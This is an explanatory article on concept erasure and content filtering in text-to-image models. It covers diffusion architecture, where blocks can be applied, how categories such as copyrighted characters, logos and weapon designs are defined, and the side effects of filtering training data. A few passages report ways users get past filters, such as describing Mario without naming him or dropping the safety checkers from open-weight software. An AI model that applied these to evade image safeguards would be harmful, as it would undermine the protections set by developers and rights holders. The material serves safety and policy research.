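# Concept erasure and category-level content filtering in text-to-image models

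## How text-to-image models work and where content can be blocked

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the internet, so a trained model can depict most things that are common there, including cartoon characters, company logos and firearms. Developers can block some of this content by filtering, which means checking the model's inputs or outputs. They can also use concept erasure, which changes a trained model, or its generation process, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept.

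A concept here is anything a user can ask a model to depict. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) counts objects such as the Eiffel Tower, painting styles, and abstract notions such as freedom as concepts. A category is a class with many members that a developer wants to block as a whole, such as "copyrighted characters" or "firearms". Blocking a category is harder than blocking a single concept because the category has members that nobody thought to list.

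### From prompt to picture

Most research on concept erasure used Stable Diffusion, an open model whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an image autoencoder. The autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder network, which expands a latent back into pixels. Rombach and colleagues worked on latents to save computation. At a compression factor of eight, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

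Generation runs in four steps:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into a set of vectors, written c. Stable Diffusion takes this encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its output is a table of 77 by 768 numbers, with one row for each word or piece of a word.
2. The software fills a latent with random numbers. At this point there is no picture at all.
3. The denoising network estimates which part of the latent is noise, given the prompt. The software removes some of that noise and runs the network again on the result, typically a few dozen times.
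4. The decoder turns the final latent into an image.

The network in the third step is the noise predictor, written ε(x_t, c), where x_t is the latent at noise level t. During training, the software encodes a captioned image, adds a known amount of random noise ε, and adjusts the network's numerical weights with the sole aim of making the squared error ‖ε − ε(x_t, c)‖² small on average. What the network can draw is spread over these weights, so a developer who wants to remove a cartoon character has no separate entry for it to delete.

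The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, the layers through which words influence regions of the image. Each of these layers has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. It multiplies the image features f by the first and the text vectors c by the other two:

Q = f W_Q, K = c W_K, V = c W_V

output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key vector. For the prompt "a red car beside a bus", each position in the image has a query (a row of Q), and each word has a key and a value (rows of K and V). The layer compares a position's query with all the keys, the softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Most of the weight goes to "car" at the positions where the car is forming. Roughly, a word's key determines where it acts in the image, and its value determines what it contributes. K and V depend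 only on the text, so erasure methods often edit W_K and W_V.

One more mechanism matters for blocking. A network that simply follows the training objective tends to follow the prompt loosely, and nearly all systems correct for this with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly dropped the condition in some fraction of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each generation step the software then computes both predictions, ε_c with the prompt and ε_u without it, and amplifies the difference:

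ε_u + α(ε_c − ε_u)

If the unconditional prediction ε_u is 0.2 and the conditional prediction ε_c is 0.5 at one point of the latent, a guidance scale of α = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.3. With α = 1, the formula returns ε_c. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)ε_c − wε_u, so α = 1 + w.) A higher scale gives pictures that fit the condition more clearly but vary less. The difference ε_c − ε_u is useful for blocking because it isolates what a piece of text adds to the picture at that step, so a developer can compute the contribution of "firearm" and subtract it.

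### How current models differ

Researchers built most erasure methods for Stable Diffusion's denoising network, a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions. Newer generators instead use a transformer, the architecture that also underlies language models. The usual example in erasure research is FLUX, a model family from the German company Black Forest Labs. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) announced the latest release on 3 December, which generates a one-megapixel image in three seconds. The underlying model learns jointly from images, video and audio, according to the company's *FLUX 3* (2026).

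The change that matters most for erasure is that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention. They process text tokens and image patches in the same attention computation, and the text vectors change from block to block along with the image. In a U-Net, W_K and W_V receive the same fixed c at every layer, so a developer can calculate in advance how an edit will affect a given word. *GEM* (2026), a paper on erasure in the newer models, found that a well-known closed-form edit (one that computes new weights directly from a formula, without further training) cannot work on the intermediate blocks because their input depends on all the blocks before them.

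Some of the old structure survives. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped keys and values between "cat" and "dog" inside FLUX's joint attention. Swapping the values turned one animal into the other, but swapping the keys had little effect on the picture's meaning. This test used only one pair of words, but it agrees with the finding by Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *EraseAnything++* that text embeddings in FLUX still correlate linearly with the attention maps, so one can still find where in the image a word acts.

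The newer networks also use rectified flow, which draws a straight line between a clean latent and pure noise, and they predict the velocity along that line instead of the noise. This is a small obstacle for steering methods, because *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) writes the guidance formula for FLUX exactly as above, with velocities in place of noise predictions. Guidance distillation, which Black Forest Labs used for its open model FLUX.2 [dev], makes a bigger practical difference. It trains the network to produce the guided result directly, which saves computation, but the two separate predictions that a steering method would adjust are then no longer available by default.

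Text encoders differ between models. The first FLUX models used T5, a language model, alongside CLIP, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a successor that couples the image transformer to a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other vocabulary entries and found that the three closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that uses such distances to decide which words belong to a target concept, or are close to it, would choose the wrong words, so Fan and colleagues asked a language model for unrelated concepts to protect instead. An edited encoder can also be reused in another model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edited only the CLIP encoder and moved it into FLUX without further training, with results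 competitive with methods that fine-tune FLUX itself. This works only if the receiving model uses CLIP.

All this limits how far published figures apply to other models. *GEM* left several popular methods out of its comparison because the methods or their existing code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. A result from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is good evidence about how a method behaves, but weaker evidence about a product on sale in late 2026.

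### Five places to intervene

A developer can block content by acting on the training data, the prompt, the generation process, the weights or the finished image. Who controls each of these depends on whether the model is hosted (users send prompts to a company's servers) or has open weights (anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine).

| Place | What a safeguard does there | Who controls it | What happens with open weights |
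|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes images or captions before training | Whoever trains the model | The effect is part of the download |
| Prompt | Refuses or rewrites a request | Whoever runs the model | The user can leave it out |
| Generation process | Alters the calculation at each denoising step | Whoever runs the model | The user can leave it out |
| Weights | Edits the trained network, or trains it further | Whoever holds the weights | The effect is part of the download |
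| Finished image | Checks the picture and withholds it | Whoever runs the model | The user can leave it out |

A hosted service can block content at all five points. Someone who downloads the weights controls three of them and can choose whether to run any filter outside the network. Fan and colleagues note that users easily bypass the safety checkers bundled with open software libraries. The other two safeguards come with the download, but they may not last, because whoever holds the weights can train the model further. Black Forest Labs expects customers to do so for ordinary reasons. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents an open model of 5.6 billion parameters that runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, with a base version meant for fine-tuning. The company also offers Klein through its own servers, so one model can run under two different sets of safeguards. Licensing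 falls between these cases. Companies can license FLUX weights and run them on their own infrastructure, where they take over day-to-day control of prompts and outputs.

The model card for an earlier release, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, lists filtering of the training data, several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, filters for prompts and images, and a final outside evaluation with about 2,800 prompts before release. But the data filtering and fine-tuning target sexual content, above all child abuse material and intimate imagery without consent. For content that infringes intellectual property, which includes copyrighted characters and logos, the card names only the input and output filters. Protection for this category on the open model therefore depends mostly on the licence, which obliges users of the weights to run those filters or review images by hand. The company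 says it may approach known deployers at random to check. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, counted about 223,000 downloads in one month.

Kim and Qi call erasure a proactive alternative to external filtering, because the model is supposed to have lost the ability to draw the concept before anyone types a prompt. This contrast is fair for open weights but weaker for a hosted service, where an image filter also acts before the user receives anything.

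People often confuse concept erasure with machine unlearning, but erasure has a narrower aim. Unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Erasure tries only to stop the model from drawing a concept, whichever examples it came from. Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes concepts are at least partly separate inside the network, so that one can be removed while the others stay. They sort erasure methods by where the methods rely on that separation, which can be in the text encoder, in cross-attention or in the rest of the U-Net.

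### What should disappear and what should stay

To say whether a safeguard worked, one has to fix what it should have removed. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, do this with a tree of concepts, of which this is a small piece:

```
vehicle
├── car
│   └── red car
└── bus
```

The target is the concept or category to remove. The erase set is the target and everything below it in the tree, and the preserve set is everything else. If the target is "vehicle", all four entries should disappear, while a traffic light should stay. If the target is "car", the erase set shrinks to "car" and "red car". "Bus" and "vehicle" are then in the preserve set, and both are neighbours, which are benign concepts close to the target in meaning or appearance. "Vehicle" is preserved even though it includes cars, because a model without cars should still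 respond to a request for a vehicle, perhaps with a bus.

These sets define two kinds of failure. Residual generation is target content that still appears, such as a red car after someone has erased "car". Collateral removal is the loss or degradation of benign content, such as buses that come out malformed or not at all. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a method can always improve on one by doing worse on the other. For example, a model that draws only grey squares has no residual generation, but it also removes all benign content.

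Saha and colleagues built their tree from 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses. They combined each object with optional sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in all, and generated four images for each prompt. They measured closeness to the target both by the similarity of the CLIP text vectors and by the number of attributes one must add, drop or change to get from one prompt to the other, so "red car" and "small red car" are one step apart.

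Inspecting 20,224 images per model by eye is impractical, so researchers use automatic measures. An image classifier assigns each image one label from a list, and the share labeled as the target concept shows how much of that concept remains. A question-answering vision model takes an image and a question such as "Is there a car in the image?" and answers yes or no. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt by computing the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two large sets of images, usually generated and real ones, and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

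CLIP score and FID are averages over many images, so they would barely change if a model lost only the ability to generate buses. Classification and question answering can detect that loss, but only if the test includes buses. Much of the field inherited an evaluation protocol that measured accuracy on only ten object classes.

The detectors make errors too, and even an unedited generator does not always draw what the prompt names. The four verifiers that Saha and colleagues used found the requested concept in about 92% of images from unedited Stable Diffusion, so 92% is the baseline for edited models. For each edited model, the four verifiers agreed to within three percentage points, which is reassuring for cars and birds because they are usually easy to identify in an image.

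## Deciding what belongs to a blocked category

The categories that developers want to block have less obvious boundaries than a category such as "car". Whether a cartoon mouse is a "copyrighted character" depends on the law and on the year, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a toy pistol is a weapon. Developers have to settle such cases in a form that software can apply, such as a list of names, a tree of sub-concepts, a set of example images or a written policy. The choice of form affects where the boundary falls.

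### Four ways to write down a category

The easiest way to define a blocked category is with a list of names. The software checks each prompt against the list, or an erasure method targets the entries one by one. But an entry for "Pluto", meant to block Disney's dog, also blocks requests for pictures of the dwarf planet. It also misses "Rover", the dog's original name according to Katten's *As the Calendar Turned Its Page, New Works Entered the Public Domain*.

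A bigger gap is that users can often get a character without naming it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. DALL·E 3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, refused prompts that named him but drew him from a description. The main tests used 50 popular characters and the open model Playground v2.5, which drew about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when it gave a 60-word description instead. GPT-4 wrote those descriptions to fit each character, so ordinary users' descriptions would probably work less often.

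The tree that Saha and colleagues built for everyday objects shortens the list of concepts to block, because each target adds everything below it to the erase set. Someone who blocks "firearm" does not have to list every kind of firearm, as long as the tree includes them. But the tree gives each concept only one place, even though many concepts fit in two. Putting toy guns under "firearm" stops toy shops from generating catalogue pictures of them, while putting them under "toy" lets realistic replicas through. The tree also makes no exceptions within a branch, so blocking "Mickey Mouse" removes every version of him since 1928, including those now in the public domain.

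A developer can define a blocked category with example images by training a classifier on pictures from inside and outside it. The classifier catches Mario even when the prompt doesn't name him, because it works from his appearance. However, its decisions depend on the examples chosen. A classifier trained on photographs of modern rifles may pass an engraved antique pistol and block a plastic replica. If the category is rare, most of the blocked images can be harmless even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 shows a blocked character and that the classifier is right 99% of the time, whether or not a character is there. Among 100,000 images, it catches 99 of the 100 that show a character. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 that don't, so about 10 of every 11 images it blocks are harmless.

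A written policy is the most flexible way to define a blocked category. The developer describes the category in ordinary sentences, including any exceptions, and a language model or vision-language model decides each case. DALL·E partly worked this way: a language model rewrote each prompt under instructions to avoid copyrighted content while staying close to what the user wanted. He et al. simulated this step with GPT-4. Given the prompt "Mario", it replaced the name with a description of his bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls, so the new prompt still described Mario. Exceptions are also hard to apply. If a policy allows weapons in museum displays, the model can't verify a user's claim that the picture is for a museum, and a stricter reading would block requests from real curators.

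### Which characters copyright covers

"Copyrighted characters" sounds like a list that somebody keeps, but in the United States courts decide the matter case by case. The copyright statute does not mention characters, although courts have long protected those that appear in drawings and films. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, set out a test in 2015 in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a dispute over replicas of the Batmobile. Judge Kernodle (2025), in *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki*, restated it. To have its own copyright, a character must

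1. have physical and also conceptual qualities, such as a personality, emotions or the ability to act on its own;
2. be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits;
3. be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile passed the court's test. It has a bat-like appearance, jet engines and a unique name, and the court cited descriptions of it as loyal to Batman. In the 2025 case, Eleanor, the Ford Mustang stolen in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, failed on all three points. Somebody is always driving the car, so it has no will of its own. It appears in eleven versions across four films, including a yellow Fastback, a grey Shelby GT-500 and a rusty wreck. Nothing sets it apart from other sports cars in films about car chases. A developer who builds the category from famous names would wrongly block Eleanor, because many film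 fans would recognise it. The court also excludes stock figures, such as a magician in the usual magician's clothes.

A character can have consistent traits without a consistent appearance. Mondaq's *DC Comics v. Mark Towle, 802 F.3d 1012 (9th Cir. 2015)* notes that the Batmobiles of 1966 and 1989 looked different from earlier ones, but the court still treated them all as one character. A classifier trained on the comic-book car could easily miss the film car. The test also may not apply nationwide. Eleanor's owners asked the Supreme Court in October 2025 whether it is the only way to qualify for protection, and The Fashion Law's *Can a Car Be a Copyrightable Character?* (2025) quotes their petition, which cites rulings from three other appeals courts against it.

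### How similar is too similar

A picture of a copyrighted character infringes only if it is substantially similar to the character's protected elements. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) explains that how similar it must be depends on the originality of the work. A highly original character gets "thick" protection, so even a loose imitation may infringe, while a plain one gets "thin" protection against close copies only. Elements that are standard in a genre get no protection, under a doctrine called *scènes à faire*, and neither does a general idea such as a cartoon mouse.

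They also proposed a way to put a number on originality:

Originality(c | x) = E[d(c, y)], with y drawn from P(· | x)

Here c is the picture to measure, x is a short description such as "a mouse", and y stands for the pictures that fit this description. The distance d between two pictures is computed from the feature vectors of a network such as CLIP. Nobody can sample every mouse picture, so an image generator supplies a few and the software averages their distances from c. For example, a picture of Mickey at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 from three generated mice would score 0.6, and a picture of an ordinary field mouse at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would score 0.2.

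In a test with one picture of Mario and one of Winnie-the-Pooh, both scored well above the generator's typical output, especially when the description was vague. Two pictures are a small sample, and a more serious weakness is that the measure defines what is ordinary by the generator's own output. This makes it least reliable for the characters that the generator has learned best. If most of the pictures generated for a phrase show Mario, Mario scores as ordinary, and Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" seems to be strongly associated with him.

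He et al. replaced the legal question with a simpler one, whether someone would recognise the picture as an existing copyrighted character. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, made this judgement with 82.5% accuracy. Recognition is a sensible measure for famous characters, but it is not the same as infringement. A recognisable parody may be lawful, and the hero of an obscure comic may be fully protected although hardly anyone would recognise him. The study also checked whether images kept the character's general traits after blocking, since someone who asks for Mickey Mouse should still get a cartoon mouse.

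### Mickey Mouse, year by year

Mickey Mouse passes every legal test for a protected character, but part of the character is in the public domain. According to Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2025*, copyright in a US work published before 1978 lasts 95 years if the owner met the formalities of the time, and it expires at the end of the calendar year. The first year the work is free to use is therefore the year of publication plus 96.

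| Published | Version of Mickey | Free in the US from |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | The original, in *Steamboat Willie* | 1 January 2024 |
| 1929 | White gloves and first spoken words | 1 January 2025 |
| 1930 | Nine more cartoons | 1 January 2026 |
| 1931 | The cartoons of that year | 1 January 2027 |
| 1940 | The sorcerer's costume in *Fantasia* | 1 January 2036 |

Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025) is the source for the nine cartoons from 1930. A filter that blocked every version of Mickey Mouse matched copyright in 2023, but it has become slightly less accurate each January since, as more of his cartoons have entered the public domain.

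The later copyrights cover only what the later works added, and only if the addition is original creative expression rather than a trivial change to the 1928 design. A careful filter would therefore have to check a picture feature by feature, allowing the gloves but blocking the sorcerer's costume. None of the four forms of specification handles this well. A written policy could at least state the rule, but the model applying it would need information about when each feature first appeared. The generator was also trained on pictures of Mickey that span almost a century, so it could easily add a modern detail to a picture of the 1928 mouse.

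The dates also apply in only one country. Tintin, the Belgian comic-book reporter, entered the public domain in the United States in 2025. Jenkins and Boyle calculate that he stays under copyright in the European Union until 2054, because the term there runs for 70 years after the author's death. A hosted service with users in both places would need a different rule in each for the same drawing.

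Disney also owns trademarks in Mickey, which do not expire on a fixed date. According to *Trademark's Role After Copyright Expiration*, a new work can still infringe them if its mouse looks too much like the present-day one. In September 2025, the law firm Morgan & Morgan asked a federal court in Florida to declare that a parody-like advertisement with the *Steamboat Willie* mouse did not infringe Disney's rights. Bloomberg Law's *Injury Firm Drops Steamboat Willie Ad Suit Against Disney* (2025) reported that the firm dropped the case in November, before Disney had filed anything, so no court decided whether the advertisement infringed.

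Parody is hard for any filter to classify, because a parody works only if the audience recognises the original. US law can excuse parody as fair use, but courts decide this case by case and sometimes disagree. A district court banned Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone*, which retold *Gone with the Wind* from the slaves' perspective, and an appeals court lifted the ban. Those judges had the whole book and heard lawyers for both sides, while an image filter has only a prompt and a picture to judge from.

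Licences are even harder to detect. According to Mondaq, DC Comics' contracts with the producers of the Batman television show and film reserved all rights not expressly granted, including merchandising. A producer with such a contract could have the right to show the Batmobile on screen but not to print the same image on a lunchbox.

### Logos, bottles and street scenes

Logos are harder to categorize than their fixed shapes suggest, because trademark law forbids uses that are likely to confuse people about who made or sponsored something, not pictures of a mark in themselves. Jenkins and Boyle give the example of Nike, which can stop other sportswear makers from using its name or swoosh because buyers would take the goods for Nike's.

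A trademark covers only certain products. Different companies lawfully sell Dove soap and Dove chocolate, and Popeyes can sell chicken although the publisher Hearst owns the name "Popeye" for cartoon strips and clothing. Whether a drawing is a trademark at all can depend on how its owner uses it. Hearst applied to register pictures of Popeye for films and television, but as of November 2024 the trademark office had not granted the applications because Hearst was not yet using those pictures to identify such products. Artists may also use a mark to refer to the thing it names. Detecting a swoosh in an image therefore doesn't settle whether its use there is lawful.

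Removing every logo would not remove every brand. Trade dress, the distinctive look of a product, can identify its maker without a name or logo. A famous cola bottle is recognisable by its shape even with a blank label, as are some trainers, handbags and cars. Researchers who study the removal of brands, which they call unbranding, therefore have to deal with shapes as well as names and logos. Including shapes makes the category much wider and its boundary much less clear than it is for logos, which are either in the picture or not. Bottles can resemble the famous one to any degree, and a strict filter would also block ordinary curved bottles.

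A filter that blocks any visible logo makes the opposite mistake. It would block a realistic picture of Times Square, which has dozens of logos in it, even though hardly anyone would conclude that one of those companies made or sponsored the picture, so the risk of confusion is low. It would also block pictures of football matches and most car parks. A developer could instead block only logos that fill more than a certain share of the image. That would allow the street scenes, but size is a poor guide to confusion. A small, sharp logo on a fake handbag would get through, while a large one in a news picture of a company's headquarters would be blocked.

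### Pictures of weapons and weapon designs

A photograph of a rifle shows what a rifle looks like. It does not tell anyone how to make one. A usable design does, whether it is a dimensioned drawing, a set of illustrated instructions or a file that a machine can follow. Developers who say that they block "weapons" may mean either category, and the two overlap much less than the shared word suggests:

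| Image | If the rule is "no firearms" | If the rule is "no usable weapon designs" |
|---|---|---|
| A toy water pistol | Blocked if it looks real enough | Allowed |
| A musket in a museum case | Blocked | Allowed |
| Soldiers with rifles in a news picture | Blocked | Allowed |
| An actor with a prop revolver | Blocked | Allowed |
| A ray gun invented for a video game | Depends on the examples or wording | Allowed |
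| A page of building instructions with no gun in view | Missed | Blocked |

The left-hand rule is easy to enforce with a classifier, but it would greatly hinder historians, journalists, film-makers and game artists. It also misses the item with the most potential for harm. The right-hand rule is closer to what most people would want, but applying it means judging whether a drawing is accurate and complete enough to use, and an ordinary image classifier lacks the expertise to do that.

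There is little evidence on the second rule. No published experiment appears to have erased weapon designs from an image generator. Work on broad themes such as violence does not fill this gap, because it concerns disturbing pictures rather than designs someone could use. Developers' documents do not always help either. For example, the training safeguards that Black Forest Labs lists for FLUX.2 [dev] are not aimed at weapons.

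The most detailed attempts to define a weapon design for software come from 3D printing. In 2026, New York and California passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. Governor Hochul signed New York's in May. California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), written while California's law was still a bill, describes their shared plan, in which software would compare each print job with a digital library of firearm parts and reject designs that are too similar. In the terms used above, this defines a category by examples.

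Both states delay the difficult part. New York's requirement starts in 2029, or later if a study group finds the technology is not ready. California's main requirement cannot begin until ASTM International, a standards organisation, has acted, and printers that people already own are exempt, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the Californian bill, dated 15 June. That version set the boundary using the state's existing definition of a firearm, which requires, among other things, that the device is "designed to be used as a weapon" and that combustion drives the projectile. The definition excludes water pistols and air pistols, even though an air pistol can look exactly like a firearm. The detection software had to recognise files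 commonly shared on internet forums, as well as modified versions of them, and take regular updates as new designs appeared. The standards had to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and could not require the software to catch every forbidden file. By August, Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) described a version that was weaker but also covered industrial machines, so the signed law may differ on these points.

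People in the industry disagree about whether this can work. An account manager at Physna, which sells shape-search software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. The chairman of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but does not expect them to work, because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that stricter matching will block people from printing harmless pipes and wall hooks. *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) also objects to the New York rule as surveillance and censorship.

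These objections concern error rates, which better software could reduce. Better software could not resolve Fabbaloo's objection that what matters is the intent behind a part, since a gun barrel and a harmless tube can have the same geometry. The June text defined some forbidden parts by what they are "designed and intended" for, but the software could examine only their shape. To deal with cases that shape could not settle, the drafters exempted printers sold exclusively to law enforcement, to certain engineering companies or to studios that make film props. Whether such a file printed would therefore depend on who had bought the printer.

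Image generators have less information than a print file provides for deciding whether an object belongs to a blocked category. A print file contains the object's exact dimensions, and even these do not always show what the object is for.

### What the pixels leave out

Whether an image belongs to a blocked category can depend on a date, a permission or a purpose. None of these is in the image, so a better classifier would not help in such cases. A white-gloved 1929 Mickey generated on 31 December 2024 could match a copy saved the next day pixel for pixel, although the copyright in that version expired at midnight. A licensed Batmobile is identical to an unlicensed one, and a swoosh in a magazine illustration may be the same swoosh that a counterfeiter prints on a shoe.

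A hosted service can look for such facts elsewhere. It could keep a table of expiry dates for each country, or link a film studio's account to the characters that the studio owns. It could also ask business customers what a picture is for, though it would have to trust their answers. Erasure can't be adjusted for each user in this way, because a developer who edits the weights changes the model for everyone who uses it, so erasing Batman would remove him for DC Comics too.

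## Removing a category from the training data

A model trained without images of firearms should have trouble generating them. Filtering the training data is the only one of the five interventions that takes place before the model is trained. A billion images are too many to check by hand, so a classifier has to sort them, and its mistakes affect what the finished model can generate.

### Scores and thresholds

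OpenAI described in detail how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. It wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content. Its staff wrote a specification of each category, gathered a few hundred examples from inside and outside it, and trained a classifier on them.

Then they looked for the classifier's mistakes. To find false alarms, they set it to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find misses, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which forbidden images these versions tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar images, which people also labelled. They then scored the whole collection with the classifier, removed every image above a threshold, and trained the text-to-image model on the rest.

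OpenAI's classifiers took only images as input. A developer can also search the captions for forbidden words, which takes less computation but misses a rifle in a photograph captioned "my grandfather in 1944".

The threshold decides which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose that a collection has a million images, that 10,000 of them show firearms, and that the classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1. With invented but plausible numbers, three thresholds might work out like this:

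| Drop images that score above | Firearm images missed | Benign images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50,000 |

Going from the first row to the last removes another 2,900 firearm images, but also another 49,000 benign ones, perhaps of cordless drills, camera tripods and men in camouflage. Even the filtering in the last row would leave 100,000 firearm images in a collection of a billion images with the same proportions.

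OpenAI set its filters to miss as few violating images as possible. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something later through further training, but making it forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the images removed did not violate OpenAI's policy.

### Which benign images disappear

While testing its filters, OpenAI discovered that the 5% of images they removed were not a random sample. A random loss of that size would hardly matter among several hundred million images. For the test, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the other copy drew some women, though fewer women than men.

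OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, which is consistent with this explanation.

The correction was to make some of the remaining images count for more during training. OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each image the weight

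w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrated the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so cats make up two thirds of what remains. Dogs are then 1.5 times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one (1/2 against 1/3), and cats 0.75 times as common (1/2 against 2/3). Weighting the images by these ratios makes each dog count twice as much as each cat, which restores the balance. OpenAI kept the second classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the filter's rule.

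After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. That is a good result for a simple method, although word counts are a rough measure of what a model will draw. Reweighting also can't help if a nudity filter has removed every picture of a swimmer, because no such pictures remain to be given more weight. For the next model, OpenAI made the filters less strict. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists a larger training set and less bias against generating women as benefits.

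Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It filtered the training images with a detector made by LAION, the organisation that had compiled them. The detector estimates the probability that an image is unsafe, and the model card *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* gives the removal threshold as 0.1. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. To make version 2.1, released within weeks, the company trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. It reported better anatomy and hands, though the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

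The filter did not cause every change that users blamed on it. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 also made it harder to generate celebrities, and many users found that adding an artist's name to a prompt no longer worked as before. According to The Decoder, Stability AI had not selectively removed artists from the training data, although some users concluded that it had. Version 2.0 did have a new text encoder, and if an encoder has not learned a name, that name can't guide the rest of the model. A model may therefore fail to generate a concept that is still in its training data.

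Many image collections have also been filtered by how well images match their accompanying text, a step unrelated to forbidden content. LAION's software used CLIP to score the match between each image and the text from its web page, and discarded poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a research collection, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Texts that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than texts that mentioned other groups. English texts passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language, and websites with non-Western country domains lost more of their images than Western ones.

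Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to label gender in about 11,000 images with a single face. The software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering, and 64% more after. Filtering removed women over 20 more often than men of the same age, but young males more often than young females. The labels are the software's guesses, and CLIP need not be the direct cause, since some websites may describe their pictures better. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data gets fewer images of these groups.

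The same filter favoured stock-photo sites and American and British news sites, whose pictures may be under copyright. Filtering for quality in this way could therefore increase the share of pictures that a copyright filter is meant to remove.

### A model trained almost without art

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) went much further than these filters and tried to train a generator without any paintings. They started from SA-1B, a collection of photographs, with captions written by a vision-language model. They removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture" (4.7% of the images), and then images whose CLIP vectors were too close to those of any of 30 art terms (16.7%).

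One of the researchers checked 10,000 random images from the filtered collection and found art in 71 of them, compared with 315 per 10,000 in the original collection. More than half of the 71 showed sculptures. The filter removed most of the art, which had made up about 3% of the collection, but it discarded about a fifth of all the images to do so, and most of those contained no art. At the rate found in the sample, about 65,000 of the 9.1 million remaining images still contain art.

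The team trained the autoencoder and the U-Net from scratch. It also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained only on text, because CLIP was trained on captioned pictures and could have reintroduced knowledge of art.

To check whether the knowledge was really missing, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a text vector that would make it produce images in Van Gogh's style. The search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and failed on the new model. The test covered only one artist, but it is useful because a model that no longer connects a style to its name can fail an ordinary prompt and still produce the style from a vector found this way.

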